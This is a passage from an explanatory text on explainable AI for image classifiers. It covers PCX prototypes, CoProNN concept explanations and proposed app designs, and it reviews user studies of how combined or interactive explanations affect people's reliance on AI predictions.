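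For every training photo of a flamingo, a feature attribution method divides the "flamingo" score among these concepts. This gives a list of numbers, ν, that measure how much the classifier relied on each concept. PCX then sorts the lists into clusters, since the classifier may recognise a close-up differently from a distant flock. The average of each cluster, μ, is a prototype, which PCX illustrates with the nearest training photo. Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, which are typical pieces of a picture, a PCX prototype is therefore a typical way of reaching an answer.

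To explain a new photo, PCX subtracts the nearest prototype:

$$\Delta = \nu - \mu$$

Suppose the prototype's scores are 0.40 for feathers, 0.40 for red and 0.20 for water, and the new photo's scores are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45. The classifier has relied on red much less than usual (−0.30) and on water much more (+0.25), so it may be recognising the lake instead of the bird. PCX also calculates how likely the photo's scores are under the clusters for the class, so software can flag unusual predictions for a person to check.

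The prototypes exposed problems in ImageNet. Some photos labelled "tiger cat" showed tigers, and some labelled "passenger car", which is a railway carriage, showed buses. Other prototypes revealed spurious signals, such as tennis balls for dogs and fences for white wolves. PCX has two practical limits. Someone still has to look at pictures to work out what each neuron represents, and an unusual prediction can be correct. For example, a young flamingo is grey, so it would get a low score for red.

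*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) defines concepts with words instead of neurons. An expert writes short descriptions of the relevant concepts, such as "smooth shiny dark brown bee", and an image generator turns each one into a set of pictures. To explain a photo of a bee, the software finds the ten generated or random pictures whose encodings are closest to the photo's. Each concept's score is its share of those ten pictures. The user then reads that the bee belongs to a certain species because some concepts are present and others absent. The classifier needs no retraining, and nobody has to label its training photos with concepts.

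Chiaburu and colleagues asked 75 people to each identify the wild bees in ten photos. People who saw only the classifier's predictions got an average of 8.05 right, and people who also saw explanations got 8.24. Given how much individual scores varied, the difference could easily be due to chance. People with explanations accepted slightly fewer of the wrong predictions (24% against 29%), but each person saw only two wrong predictions. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people spot mistakes, but these results don't establish that.

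The word "because" in CoProNN's explanations is also doubtful, since the method shows that a photo's encoding resembles the encodings of brown bee pictures, but not that the colour brown affected the predicted species. The method works only if the expert can distinguish every species by visible concepts, which is difficult when males and females of one species look different.

Other designs attach names to prototypes. Proto-Caps, a model for judging lung nodules on scans, gives a score and a prototype for each of several properties that radiologists use. Six radiologists found its explanations helpful, but the explanations could increase their confidence in wrong predictions.

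The researchers proposed a similar design for Merlin after interviewing users of the app, seven of whom had suggested combining prototypes with something else. The app would draw boxes around the parts of the user's photo that matched prototypes. Tapping a box would show the prototype with a short description, such as "white stripes across the folded wing". Developers and birders would choose the prototypes together, leaving out uninteresting ones such as feet, and the app would show the numbers only on request.

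The description would tell users what a matched patch is supposed to show, which they often can't work out themselves. But somebody has to write it, and if a prototype responds to several things at once, as the one for the hummingbird's throat seemed to, a simple label will hide this.

### When more information helps

Adding a second explanation seems to help most when it supplies information the first lacks, such as the name of a highlighted part, and when users can open it as needed. A second explanation that repeats the first gives people more to read and may just make the AI more persuasive.

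Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, tested a combination of features and examples. Their 274 participants identified birds in 12 photos with help from an AI that was right about seven of them. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion, and could then revise their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. The other three groups also saw either a SHAP heatmap, the two most similar training photos, or those similar photos with SHAP heatmaps on them.

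| Explanation | Correct before the AI's suggestion | Correct after it | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Features | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Features and examples | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Showing features and examples together was no better than showing examples alone. When pooled, the two groups that saw examples took more of the AI's good advice than the group that saw only features, but they gave up more of their own right answers than people who saw no explanation. The differences in final accuracy were small.

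Casolin and colleagues suggest that the combination overloaded people, and note that they had designed it to present the same information in two ways. Overload may not fully explain the result, because confused people might be expected to ignore the AI, but these people followed it more readily. The result also covers only one method of each type.

In Furby and colleagues' other experiment, 104 people played blackjack with advice from a bottleneck model, whose concepts included the total value of the player's cards. When the model was accurate, people who saw concept scores made the right move 91.0% of the time, compared with 84.6% for people who saw only the advice and 83.4% for those who also had sliders and heatmaps along with the scores. When the model was less accurate, people who had concept scores without the extra tools made the right move 81.4% of the time, and those who also had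 sliders and heatmaps did slightly better. Each group had only about 13 people, so this is at most a hint that extra tools are more useful when there are more mistakes to find.

Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, looked at ways to add information without showing it all at once. Their 24 participants, who had varied knowledge of birds and machine learning, tried mock-ups of heatmaps, concept lists and prototypes. Each came in a fixed version and three interactive ones:

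- Labels appeared when people moved the cursor over a heatmap or prototype, naming the nearest part of the bird. On a concept list, the cursor made a dot appear on the matching part of the photo.
- A slider hid the less important parts of the explanation.
- Menus let people edit the bird, for example by turning a red wing blue, and see how the prediction and the explanation changed.

Eighteen people liked the labels. Participants found it significantly easier to connect pixels to their meaning with labels than with any other version, and they preferred labels to the fixed explanations overall. The labels added information, but one participant said it didn't feel like more. Twelve people said the slider made explanations less overwhelming.

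The editing menus overwhelmed 12 people. Six menus with two options each allow 64 birds, and each edit could change the picture, the prediction and the explanation together. In 61 of 72 trials, people coped by making one edit at a time and undoing it before trying another. Yet 20 people found editing useful for understanding how the AI worked in general, so dropping the feature because it was tiring would be a mistake.

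Panigrahi and colleagues recommend allowing only one edit at a time, limiting the number of options, and making the fixed explanation good enough that nobody has to use the interactive tools. They also warn that people might keep editing a picture until the explanation matches what they already believe. Their study measured participants' opinions rather than their decisions, and participants had only about two minutes with each mock-up.
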